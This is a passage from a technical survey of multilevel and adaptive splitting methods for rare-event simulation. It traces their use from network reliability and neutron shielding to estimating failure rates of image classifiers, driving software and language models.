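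Adding an artificial time solves this. Suppose every link is down at time 0 and comes up at a random repair time. If link $i$ is down with probability $u_i$ in the real problem, its repair time is exponentially distributed with rate $-\ln u_i$. The probability that the link is still down at time $t$ is then $u_i^{\,t}$, which equals $u_i$ at time 1. The network at time 1 is therefore the original network, and it fails if the points first become connected after time 1. That connection time serves as the importance, and times before 1 serve as thresholds.

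For example, take two points joined by two parallel links, each down with probability 1/1,000. The probability that both are still down at time $t$ is $10^{-6t}$. With a threshold every 0.05 units of time, each stage has a probability of about 1/2, and the product over the twenty stages by time 1 is $10^{-6}$. For static problems, using repair times therefore overcomes L'Ecuyer and colleagues' objection to splitting systems that fail in two steps.

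Elperin, Gertsbakh and Lomonosov used repair times in 1991 for a different simulation method. Cancela, Murray and Rubino combined repair times with splitting in *Splitting in Source–Terminal Network Reliability Estimation* (2008). Botev, L'Ecuyer, Rubino, Simard and Tuffin then added Markov chain moves in *Static Network Reliability Estimation via Generalized Splitting*.

Their move redraws the repair times one link at a time and never has to reject anything. The program asks whether the points would already be connected at the current threshold if this link were up. If so, it draws a repair time later than the threshold. If not, it draws one freely. Here is a made-up move for two points joined by an upper route through links a and b and a lower route through links c and d, with the threshold at 0.4:

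| Link | Old repair time | Would this link connect the points by 0.4? | New repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | No, b is down | 0.6 |
| b | 0.7 | No, a is now down | 0.3 |
| c | 0.5 | Yes, d is up | 0.9, drawn from times after 0.4 |
| d | 0.2 | No, c is down | 0.1 |

With the old repair times, the points become connected at time 0.5 through the lower route, and with the new ones, at 0.6 through the upper route. If the next threshold is 0.55, only the changed copy passes it.

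Generalized splitting starts from a single random set of repair times. If it passes the first threshold, the program makes two moves in succession and keeps each resulting state that passes the second threshold. It repeats this from each state it keeps, using the next threshold. With $m$ thresholds, the estimate is the number of states that pass the last one, divided by $2^{m-1}$, and the user averages many such runs. Moves that barely change the samples increase the variance but don't bias the estimate, because each chain starts in the right distribution and so remains in it.

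### Small networks and large ones

In *Static network reliability estimation under the Marshall-Olkin copula* (2015), Botev, L'Ecuyer and colleagues extended the method to links that fail together. In their model, shocks arrive at random times, and each takes down either one link or all the links at a node. The network fails if the shocks before time 1 disconnect the points. The thresholds are now later times, since the network is much more likely to have failed by time 1,000 than by time 1.

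The main competing method was permutation Monte Carlo, which draws only the order of the shocks and then calculates the exact probability of failure given that order. The table compares splitting with a refined version of this method, with relative errors in brackets.

| Network | Possible shocks | Splitting | Permutation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodecahedron, 30 links | 48 | $1.59 \times 10^{-20}$ (1.2%) | $1.58 \times 10^{-20}$ (1.8%) |
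| Three dodecahedra in parallel | 144 | $4.13 \times 10^{-24}$ (1.3%) | $1.20 \times 10^{-29}$ (75%) |
| Grid of 20 by 20 nodes | 1,158 | $8.46 \times 10^{-10}$ (2.5%) | $9.61 \times 10^{-10}$ (30%) |
| Grid of 40 by 40 nodes | 4,718 | $7.98 \times 10^{-10}$ (7.6%) | $5.2 \times 10^{-35}$ (100%) |

For the single dodecahedron, the permutation method was ten times more efficient, because each of its samples took far less computing. In the larger networks, only a tiny fraction of the possible orders contributes much to the probability of failure, and the method almost never draws one. In the largest grid, its estimate was too low by a factor of about $10^{25}$.

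Splitting can also mislead, though by a smaller amount. For the largest grid with much rarer shocks, two versions of splitting gave estimates of $5.0 \times 10^{-20}$ and $8.9 \times 10^{-20}$, each with a reported error of about 12%. With ten times as many runs, both gave about $7.7 \times 10^{-20}$, so the lower estimate had been about 35% too low.

The states that pass the last threshold also show which combinations of failures disconnect the network. But they may not be a representative sample if a few lucky runs produce most of them. Botev and L'Ecuyer (2019), in *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting*, found that the accuracy of such a sample depends mainly on how much the number of final states varies between runs, which the user can measure.

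### Subset simulation

By then, structural engineers had been combining thresholds with Markov chain moves for more than a decade. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, called their version subset simulation. An earlier chapter, *Subset Simulation* (2000), already used a special Markov chain to produce the conditional samples.

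The ordinary Metropolis move fails when there are many inputs. With 1,000 independent normal inputs, a random step of about half a standard deviation in each typically multiplies the joint density by $e^{-125}$, so the program would reject essentially every proposal. Au and Beck's modified move accepts or rejects the change to each input separately, then checks the whole sample against the threshold. With the same step size, it accepts about 84% of the changes to individual inputs.

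### Setting the thresholds during the run

Botev and colleagues place their thresholds with a pilot run. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation*, wanted a method for users who do not know enough about a system to place thresholds in advance. Their solution, adaptive multilevel splitting, takes each threshold from the current samples. With 1,000 samples and a rule of keeping the best 10%, it works like this:

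1. The program draws 1,000 samples and ranks them by importance.
2. It sets the threshold at the importance of the 900th from the bottom.
3. It discards the 900 samples at or below the threshold and multiplies the estimate, which starts at 1, by 100/1,000.
4. It copies the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 samples again, and changes each copy by Markov chain moves that stay above the threshold.
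5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the next threshold would lie in the failure region. It then multiplies the estimate by the fraction of samples that fail.

If the samples are trajectories, step 4 doesn't need such moves. Instead, the program restarts each copy from the point where it crossed the threshold, with fresh random numbers.

Suppose a system has 100 independent normal inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fails if their sum exceeds 50. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, so the exact probability of failure is $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. The table compares a made-up run with the exact values.

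| Round | Threshold in the run | Exact threshold | Estimated probability of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 12.8 | $10^{-1}$ |
| 2 | 23.1 | 23.3 | $10^{-2}$ |
| 3 | 31.0 | 30.9 | $10^{-3}$ |
| 4 | 37.0 | 37.2 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 5 | 42.8 | 42.6 | $10^{-5}$ |
| 6 | 47.7 | 47.5 | $10^{-6}$ |

After the sixth round, 301 of the 1,000 samples have a sum above 50, so the estimate is $3.01 \times 10^{-7}$. The thresholds get closer together because the tail of the normal distribution falls faster and faster. The user did not have to know this in advance.

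If all the samples in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 24%. Direct simulation would need about 62 million evaluations of the system to reach the same precision. The adaptive run needs 6,400 evaluations with one move per copy, or 55,000 with ten. One move would leave the copies far from independent, so 55,000 is the more realistic figure.

The program can also discard fewer samples per round. Walter (2015), in *Rare event simulation and splitting for discontinuous random variables*, notes that users who fix the fraction kept usually choose between 10% and 50%. A program with $N$ samples can instead discard only the lowest in each round and multiply the estimate by $1-1/N$. The squared relative error is then $p^{-1/N}-1$, assuming independent replacements. In the example, the relative error is 12% after about 15,000 rounds. Each round requires only one new sample,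 so reaching a given precision takes about a third less computing than when keeping 10%.

### What is known about bias

The adaptive thresholds are random and depend on the same samples that the program uses for the estimate, but in the ideal case this causes no bias. Suppose the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ independent importances, and let $q$ be the true probability of exceeding it. New samples drawn from above the threshold fail with probability $p/q$. The average of $1/q$ over all possible thresholds is exactly $n/(n-k)$, and the program multiplies by $(n-k)/n$, so these factors cancel. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) proves that the estimator is unbiased for any $k$.

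If the program put the threshold at the 901st of 1,000 samples and still multiplied by 1/10, it would overestimate by 1% per round. With the 91st of 100 samples, it would overestimate by 11% per round. Walter traces the bias in some versions to treating the threshold as an exact quantile in this way.

Ties cause a different problem, and they are common when the importance takes only whole-number values. If 40 of 1,000 samples share the lowest importance, the program has to remove all 40 and multiply by 0.96; removing only one and multiplying by 0.999 is wrong. If all the samples tie, none can replace the others, and the run ends.

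The proof for the ideal case also assumes that the program can draw independent samples from above any threshold. Markov chain moves only approximate this. Bachoc and colleagues note that the results approach the ideal case as the number of moves per copy grows, but in 2014 *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* reported that there were still very few convergence results for adaptive thresholds with such moves. A cautious user can treat the adaptive run as a pilot, fix the thresholds it finds, and then use generalized splitting, which is unbiased with any number of moves.

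The theory is stronger for trajectories, because restarting a copy with fresh random numbers involves no approximation. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) state in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* that the adaptive estimator is unbiased for any number of trajectories and any suitable importance function, as long as the program handles ties correctly.

Adaptive thresholds do not make up for a poor importance function. Bréhier and Lelièvre consider the probability that a fluctuating quantity is above some level at a fixed final time. If the importance function is just the current value, the program may select trajectories that exceed the level early and then fall back. Every trajectory can pass the last threshold and still miss the event, in which case the estimate is zero. They fix this by making the importance function also depend on time.

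Static problems have a similar weakness. *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for the uncertainty software library OpenTURNS, warns that subset simulation does not converge to the true probability for some shapes of failure region. This can happen if the importance at first rises fastest in a direction that does not lead to failure. The early thresholds then eliminate the samples on the side where the system fails, and short moves cannot take the remaining samples back there.

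### Adaptive splitting returns to shields

Nuclear engineers tried both approaches on the problem Kahn had started with. Bachoc and colleagues treated a neutron's whole path as a single sample and changed it with Hastings-Metropolis moves. This was awkward because a changed path may have more or fewer collisions than the old one, so the number of random inputs varies. They proved that the moves converge for a similar but simpler process and tested the method on constant-speed neutrons in a simplified shield. It clearly outperformed direct simulation when the probability was small.

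Louvin, Dumonteil and colleagues (2017) split the trajectory instead, in *Adaptive multilevel splitting for Monte Carlo particle transport*. They built adaptive splitting into a development version of TRIPOLI-4, a French transport code. The program first simulates a batch of $n$ neutrons directly and stores every collision. A neutron's importance is the highest value it reached at any collision. In each round the program discards the $k$ neutrons with the lowest importance, along with any ties, and restarts copies of randomly chosen survivors from their first collision above the threshold. All the neutrons share one weight, which the program multiplies by the fraction kept in each round. The program stops once at least $n-k+1$ neutrons have reached the detector.

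The user provides only $k$ and an importance function, whereas Booth had to adjust cell importances over several runs. The researchers tested how much these choices matter in a 10 cm by 10 cm box filled with helium, with a neutron source in one corner and a detector in the opposite corner. A boron cylinder between them absorbs nearly every neutron that enters it, so most neutrons that reach the detector have gone around it. One importance function was the reciprocal of the distance to the detector. The other, a map that TRIPOLI-4 computes in advance, accounts for the neutron's energy and direction. Each calculation took 48 hours, with 10,000 neutrons per batch in the adaptive runs.

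| Importance function | Share discarded per round | Batches completed | Relative error | Gain in figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct simulation) | – | 58,634 | 13.5% | 1 |
| Distance | 0.01% | 68 | 4.45% | 9 |
| Distance | 1% | 6,123 | 1.25% | 116 |
| Distance | 50% | 8,661 | 1.09% | 152 |
| Computed map | 0.01% | 105 | 1.80% | 55 |
| Computed map | 1% | 4,572 | 0.36% | 1,372 |
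| Computed map | 50% | 7,690 | 0.37% | 1,359 |

Discarding one neutron at a time, which is best in theory, did worst here. With the distance function, it gave the most precise result per batch, but a batch took about 42 minutes, compared with 20 seconds when the program discarded half the neutrons at a time. Discarding anywhere from 1% to 50% worked about equally well. Louvin and colleagues warn that discarding many at a time could worsen results where neutrons must pass through a narrow opening, because the thresholds are then further apart and the program may miss the opening.

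In three metres of water, direct simulation gave no result beyond 160 cm. Adaptive splitting, using distance from the source as the importance, gave estimates all the way to the detector, but direct simulation was more efficient within 70 cm of the source. The computed importance map improved the figure of merit at the detector by up to a factor of four, but it can take much more effort to set up than a distance-based importance.

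The shared weight makes it easier to measure the energy that each photon leaves in a detector. A photon that deposits 1 MeV, leaves, returns and deposits another 1 MeV counts as a single event of 2 MeV. With weight windows, the photon's weight may change between the two visits, and the program has to reconstruct the whole history to score it correctly. Adaptive splitting never discards a photon that has reached the detector, and it applies the shared weight only at the end. In a six-hour test with a sodium source and a germanium detector, the energy spectrum agreed with that of direct simulation and included high-energy events that direct simulation missed.

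All these gains are relative to direct simulation. Louvin and colleagues did not compare their method with well-tuned weight windows, so the tests show that adaptive splitting is easy to set up and robust, but not that it is faster than the methods shield designers already had.

Dumonteil, Frohlicher and colleagues presented the method at a workshop on rare-event simulation in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting for Particle Transport* (2021). *Generational variance reduction in Monte Carlo criticality simulations* (2023) draws on the same literature but aims to reduce unwanted correlations in simulations of chain reactions, the subject of the first neutron simulations on ENIAC.

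## Estimating how often learned systems fail

Inspecting the millions of numbers a neural network learns from examples does not reveal how often it will fail. Formal verification tries to prove that no input within given limits makes the network fail, but this takes too much computing for large networks and does not show how common failing inputs are when they exist. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead estimated the probability that a random disturbance of an input makes the network fail. They used multilevel splitting, which Sebastian Nowozin had suggested to them, and cited Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper for the method.

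### From neutrons to noisy images

An image classifier calculates an output for each class and chooses the class with the highest one. Let $z_i(x)$ be the output for class $i$ on image $x$, and let $c$ be the right class. The score is the best wrong class's output minus the right class's:

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c}\,\big(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\big)$$

Suppose a clean picture of a 3 gives an output of 9 for "3" and 5 for "8", the wrong class with the highest output. Its score is 5 − 9 = −4. With random noise added, the outputs might be 7 and 6.5, which raises the score to −0.5. If the output for "8" exceeds the output for "3", the score is positive and the network gives the wrong answer.

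This score takes the place of depth in a shield:

| Neutrons in a shield | Noisy images |
|---|---|
| A neutron | One noisy version of the image |
| Depth in the slab | The score |
| A boundary between layers | A threshold on the score |
| The far side | A score of zero or more |
| New random numbers for each copy's flight | Markov chain moves that change each copy's noise |
| Fraction of neutrons that get through | Fraction of noisy versions that the network gets wrong |

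Splitting for learned systems uses the same product of conditional probabilities and the same copying as in shielding calculations, but Markov chain moves had to replace the neutron's later flight. Webb and colleagues used adaptive thresholds, usually with 10,000 samples. They kept the highest-scoring 10% in each round and made up to 2,000 moves per sample.

Webb and colleagues also needed a new stopping rule. A few neutrons can always get through concrete, but a network may classify every noisy version correctly. The probability of failure is then exactly zero, and the thresholds would keep rising without ever reaching a score of zero. They therefore end the run and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen floor. In one experiment the floor was $e^{-250}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-109}$, which takes about 109 rounds to reach.

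### Checks against direct simulation

The first test used a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. It came with 500 properties, each a statement about the network's answers within a given range of inputs. Formal verification had already shown that 172 could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Direct simulation with ten billion samples per property missed eight of the rarest failures.

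They then estimated failure probabilities for larger networks that classify images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). The table gives the time for one estimate.

| Test | Samples in splitting | Time for splitting | Samples in direct simulation | Time for direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | 10,000 | About 3 seconds | $10^{10}$ | About 3 minutes |
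| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | A few minutes | $5 \times 10^{9}$ | About 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 300 | 5 to 15 minutes | $5 \times 10^{6}$ | About an hour |

The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for direct simulation to measure. In the car test, Webb and colleagues made the detailed comparison only for probabilities above about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Their smallest estimates for images are far below what direct simulation could check, so confidence in them depends on the moves mixing well. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results, but runs can also agree when they all miss the same failures.

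The number of moves per sample mattered more for larger images. The MNIST estimates were acceptable with 250 moves and very accurate with 1,000, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values, needed more. In theory, keeping a larger share of the samples each round reduces the variance, but in practice it biased the estimates. Keeping half instead of a tenth takes about three times as many rounds, so small errors from imperfect mixing probably built up more.

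Webb and colleagues also tracked one network as it was trained to resist noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Its failure probability fell during training under noise of up to 0.2, but under noise of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training images. A yes-or-no verification method would have shown much less of this change, and the one they used for comparison ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

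### A test with two samples

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, asked the simpler question of whether the failure probability is below a limit chosen by the user. The paper is directly connected to the earlier work on adaptive splitting through Mathias Rousset, who co-wrote both the 2015 proof that the ideal version is unbiased and the 2017 study that built the method into the neutron transport code TRIPOLI-4. The paper also thanks Arnaud Guyader, who had introduced adaptive splitting with Frédéric Cérou in 2007.

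Their program discards only the lowest-scoring sample in each round and replaces it with a changed copy of another. With $N$ samples and perfect mixing, the number of rounds before a run reaches failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean

$$N \ln\frac{1}{p},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of failure. With two samples and $p = 10^{-30}$, that is about 138 rounds. The program certifies the network only if 167 rounds pass without a failure. If the true probability is above $10^{-30}$, a run lasts that long at most 1% of the time. At 40 moves per round, the whole test takes fewer than 7,000 evaluations of the network.

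Tit and colleagues estimate that their method needs about a ten-thousandth of the computation of Webb and colleagues' method, partly because it refreshes one sample per round instead of all of them. But two samples are enough only for a yes-or-no answer. Each round halves the running estimate, so after 138 rounds a typical run would estimate the probability at about $3 \times 10^{-42}$ when the true value is $10^{-30}$. The estimator is still unbiased, because a few runs finish early and give far larger values. The test avoids the problem by comparing the number of rounds with its known distribution.

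An experiment on MNIST compared the test with DeepPoly, a verification method that can prove some images safe but leaves others undecided. The experiment used four networks and a limit of $10^{-35}$.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved safe by DeepPoly | Passed the splitting test | Time for DeepPoly | Time for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
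| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 1.0 s |

The share of images with no failing version lies between the two percentages. DeepPoly's figure is too low if DeepPoly fails to prove some safe images safe, and the splitting test's figure is too high if the test passes images whose failures are extremely rare. At the largest noise level the gap is 63 percentage points, so neither method provides much information about the images in between.

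The test also worked on two large networks for ordinary photographs, with a limit of $10^{-15}$. For one, ResNet50, 81 of 100 photographs passed when each pixel could change by up to 0.02, and 59 passed at 0.06. Tests took about 1,200 to 1,500 evaluations on average. To support the same claim with 99% confidence, direct simulation would need about $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ samples without a failure.

A later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), points out that these methods ignore the network's gradients, which show how its outputs respond to small changes in the input and take little computation. It proposes an estimator that uses them.

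### Failures that the score or the noise model misses

Tit and colleagues' test on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows that splitting can miss a failure. They checked five properties on each of 45 networks and compared the results with those of ERAN, a verification program. The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN had proved safe, but it also passed nine in which ERAN had found the property to be false. It gave the same wrong answers in ten repetitions.

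They attribute the nine errors to the limit of $10^{-50}$ being too high. That may be right, but the networks take only five inputs, so a cube-shaped region with that share of the volume would span just one ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems at least as likely that the score sometimes led both samples away from the failing region. Something similar happens with two queues in series when the thresholds depend only on the second queue. In an image, one kind of noise might quickly bring "8" almost level with "3" but never past it, while another kind raises "5" slowly at first but eventually past "3". The early thresholds would then favour the noise that never causes an error.

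If the test rejects a network, however, it has found an input that fails, and anyone can check that input. ERAN reached no decision in six of the 225 cases. The splitting test rejected four of these, so those four properties are certainly false. It passed the other two, which is weaker evidence that those properties hold.

A tiny probability of failure under random noise also gives little protection against an attacker. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a failing region half as wide as the noise range in every pixel takes up only $1/2^{784}$, or about $10^{-236}$, of the volume. Random noise will almost certainly never land there, and Webb and colleagues' program would return zero. An attacker who follows the network's gradients might still find the region easily. Webb and colleagues therefore recommend their measure for failures that arise by chance and warn that it may be unsuitable when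 there is an effective adversary.

The estimate counts only failures on inputs that the assumed distribution includes. In these experiments, the noise changes each pixel independently within a fixed range. A network that passes with a failure probability limit of $10^{-35}$ could still fail often in fog or when the camera is tilted, because the estimate covers neither condition.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) measures how much a wrong distribution harms an estimate. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often small language models, given random input text, choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. Their score is the target token's output minus the highest output of any other token, the same kind of margin as for images. Text can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so they split and moved the network's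 activations (the internal numbers from which it calculates its outputs), which required fitting a distribution to them.

Parulekar and Liu tested 256 tokens on each of eight kinds of text, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion direct samples for each kind of text. Splitting was less biased than the best earlier method, which tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, but its accuracy varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low. They ruled out an insufficient number of moves as the main cause and traced the low estimates to the fitted distribution, whose tails did not match those of the real activations. More computing would therefore have made these estimates more precise without correcting them.

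### Copying a simulated drive partway through

A simulated drive through traffic unfolds over time, so a program can copy the simulation partway through. As with RESTART, the simulator must be able to save its state and resume from it with fresh random numbers. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) sets out these two conditions for a different application. For a self-driving car, the saved state must include the driving software's memory, such as its current estimate of where the other vehicles are.

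*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) did this for a lane change on a motorway. The car starts at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 25 metres ahead, while two other vehicles move into its path. Each simulation covers four seconds in 40 steps. The car's learned part is a neural network that detects vehicles from laser measurements. An optimisation program sets the steering and speed, and the splitting method treats this program as a black box, as it would a learned controller.

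Simulating realistic laser measurements is hard, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the detector with a statistical model of its errors. They fitted this model to 65,500 examples of the detector's results on real data. The only source of randomness is this model, which samples at each step whether the car fails to detect a vehicle and, if not, how far off the measured position is.

They measured progress by how close the car had come to breaking a traffic rule. Under a simplified rule that the car must always stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front, a gap of 26 metres leaves a margin of 6 metres. The trajectory's value is the smallest margin so far. This value can never rise, so a trajectory that has crossed a threshold cannot go back, just as the greatest depth a neutron has reached cannot decrease.

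The program starts with 250 complete drives. In each round it replaces the 25 safest with copies of randomly chosen survivors, each copied up to the moment it first crossed the new threshold. It then simulates the rest of each copied drive with fresh detection errors. Like RESTART, the method continues from the state at a crossing, but its fixed population and adaptive thresholds make it more like the version in TRIPOLI-4.

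Innes and Ramamoorthy tested four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and repeated each calculation five times. One competing method was importance sampling with a neural network that learned which detection errors to make more common. The last column gives the reference values from 100,000 direct runs.

| Rule | Splitting | Direct simulation, 250 runs | Learned importance sampling | Reference |
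|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | $8.8 \times 10^{-3}$ (±$6.2 \times 10^{-3}$) | $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ (±$2.1 \times 10^{-3}$) | 0 | $7.6 \times 10^{-22}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Do not hold up traffic | $4.7 \times 10^{-3}$ (±$3.4 \times 10^{-3}$) | 0 | $4.4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ |
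| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ (±$1.8 \times 10^{-3}$) | 0 | 0 | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Splitting's estimates came close to the reference for the first three rules. Importance sampling did very badly. For the rule about holding up traffic, it produced more and more failures as it learned, yet its estimate of the failure probability kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that it had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely failures and neglected the common ones.

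The comparison with direct simulation is less convincing, because splitting used more simulations. With 10% discarded per round, it takes about 45 rounds to reach the probability for the first rule, which adds about 1,100 partial drives to the original 250. The same number of complete direct runs would have given a relative error of about 28%, while the spread reported for splitting is about 70% of the estimate. Partial drives take less computing than complete ones, but the table does not show that splitting saved any computing for this rule. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates comparisons of efficiency.

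For the rarest rule, the estimate is seven times the reference value, which comes from only about five failures. The stated spread is also too large to be the standard deviation of five estimates with that average, since none of them can be negative. Splitting worked poorly here because all the trajectories sometimes had the same value, so there were no better ones to copy. This happened too often when the method discarded too few or too many trajectories per round.

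These estimates cover detection errors in one scene, where each vehicle always starts from the same position and the other drivers always behave the same way. If the model of the detector's errors is wrong, for example about how often it misses a partly hidden car, the estimated failure probability will be wrong too.

Other researchers treat the complete drive as a single random input. They collect all the random numbers that a simulation will use, change some of them with Markov chain moves, and run the simulation again from the start. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes this form of splitting and cites *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) as an application to driving policies with many parameters. The simulator does not need to save its state, but the program must control the random numbers and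 repeat the early part of the drive every time. A small change near the start may also alter everything that follows, whereas a copy made partway through a drive keeps the progress up to that point.

### Partial texts

A language model generates text by sampling one token at a time, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each generated text as a trajectory. A program can copy a half-written text exactly and let the model finish each copy differently, so splitting needs neither a special simulator nor Markov chain moves.

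Progress toward the rare event is hard to measure. A program can rate a finished story for offensive content, but the first half of a story that later becomes offensive may look harmless. As with queues, the ideal measure is the probability of reaching the rare event from the text so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that, before the first token, this is the probability the user wants to estimate. Training another model to predict it is also hard, because ordinary samples contain few examples of the event.

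In October 2026, Liu, Didier and colleagues tried splitting partial texts, using a relative of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). The program pauses at intervals, sorts the partial texts into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies. The copies in a group share its total weight equally. If three texts with a combined weight of 0.02 form a group that is due 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0002. The groups do not have to form a scale from safe to dangerous, so the method can work without a single measure of progress. Any grouping gives an unbiased estimate, but a poor grouping increases the variance.

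In their main test, Liu and colleagues used a small model that writes children's stories. For one opening, the probability of a toxic story was about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and each run generated 14,336 stories. Grouping partial stories by their toxicity score was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct simulation, measured by the number of stories needed for a given precision. Random groups reduced this to 0.18. They then grouped the stories by the model's internal activations early on and switched to the toxicity score later. Three versions of this scheme were 1.0 to 2.2 times as efficient as direct simulation.

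Even in the best version, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the probability, so a user would need many runs. The reference value is uncertain too, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories among just over a million. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies often do not provide. Without them, a user can use only the toxicity score or an external measure of similarity between texts.

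They also tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful requests in several categories. In the three categories with detailed results, the mixed grouping came closer to the reference values than the score alone did. But the probabilities in those categories were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough to estimate with a few thousand direct samples.

Another 2026 paper, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies adaptive thresholds to language models by varying a random vector of inputs rather than splitting partial texts. The method therefore needs no measure of progress for an unfinished text and no access to the model's activations.
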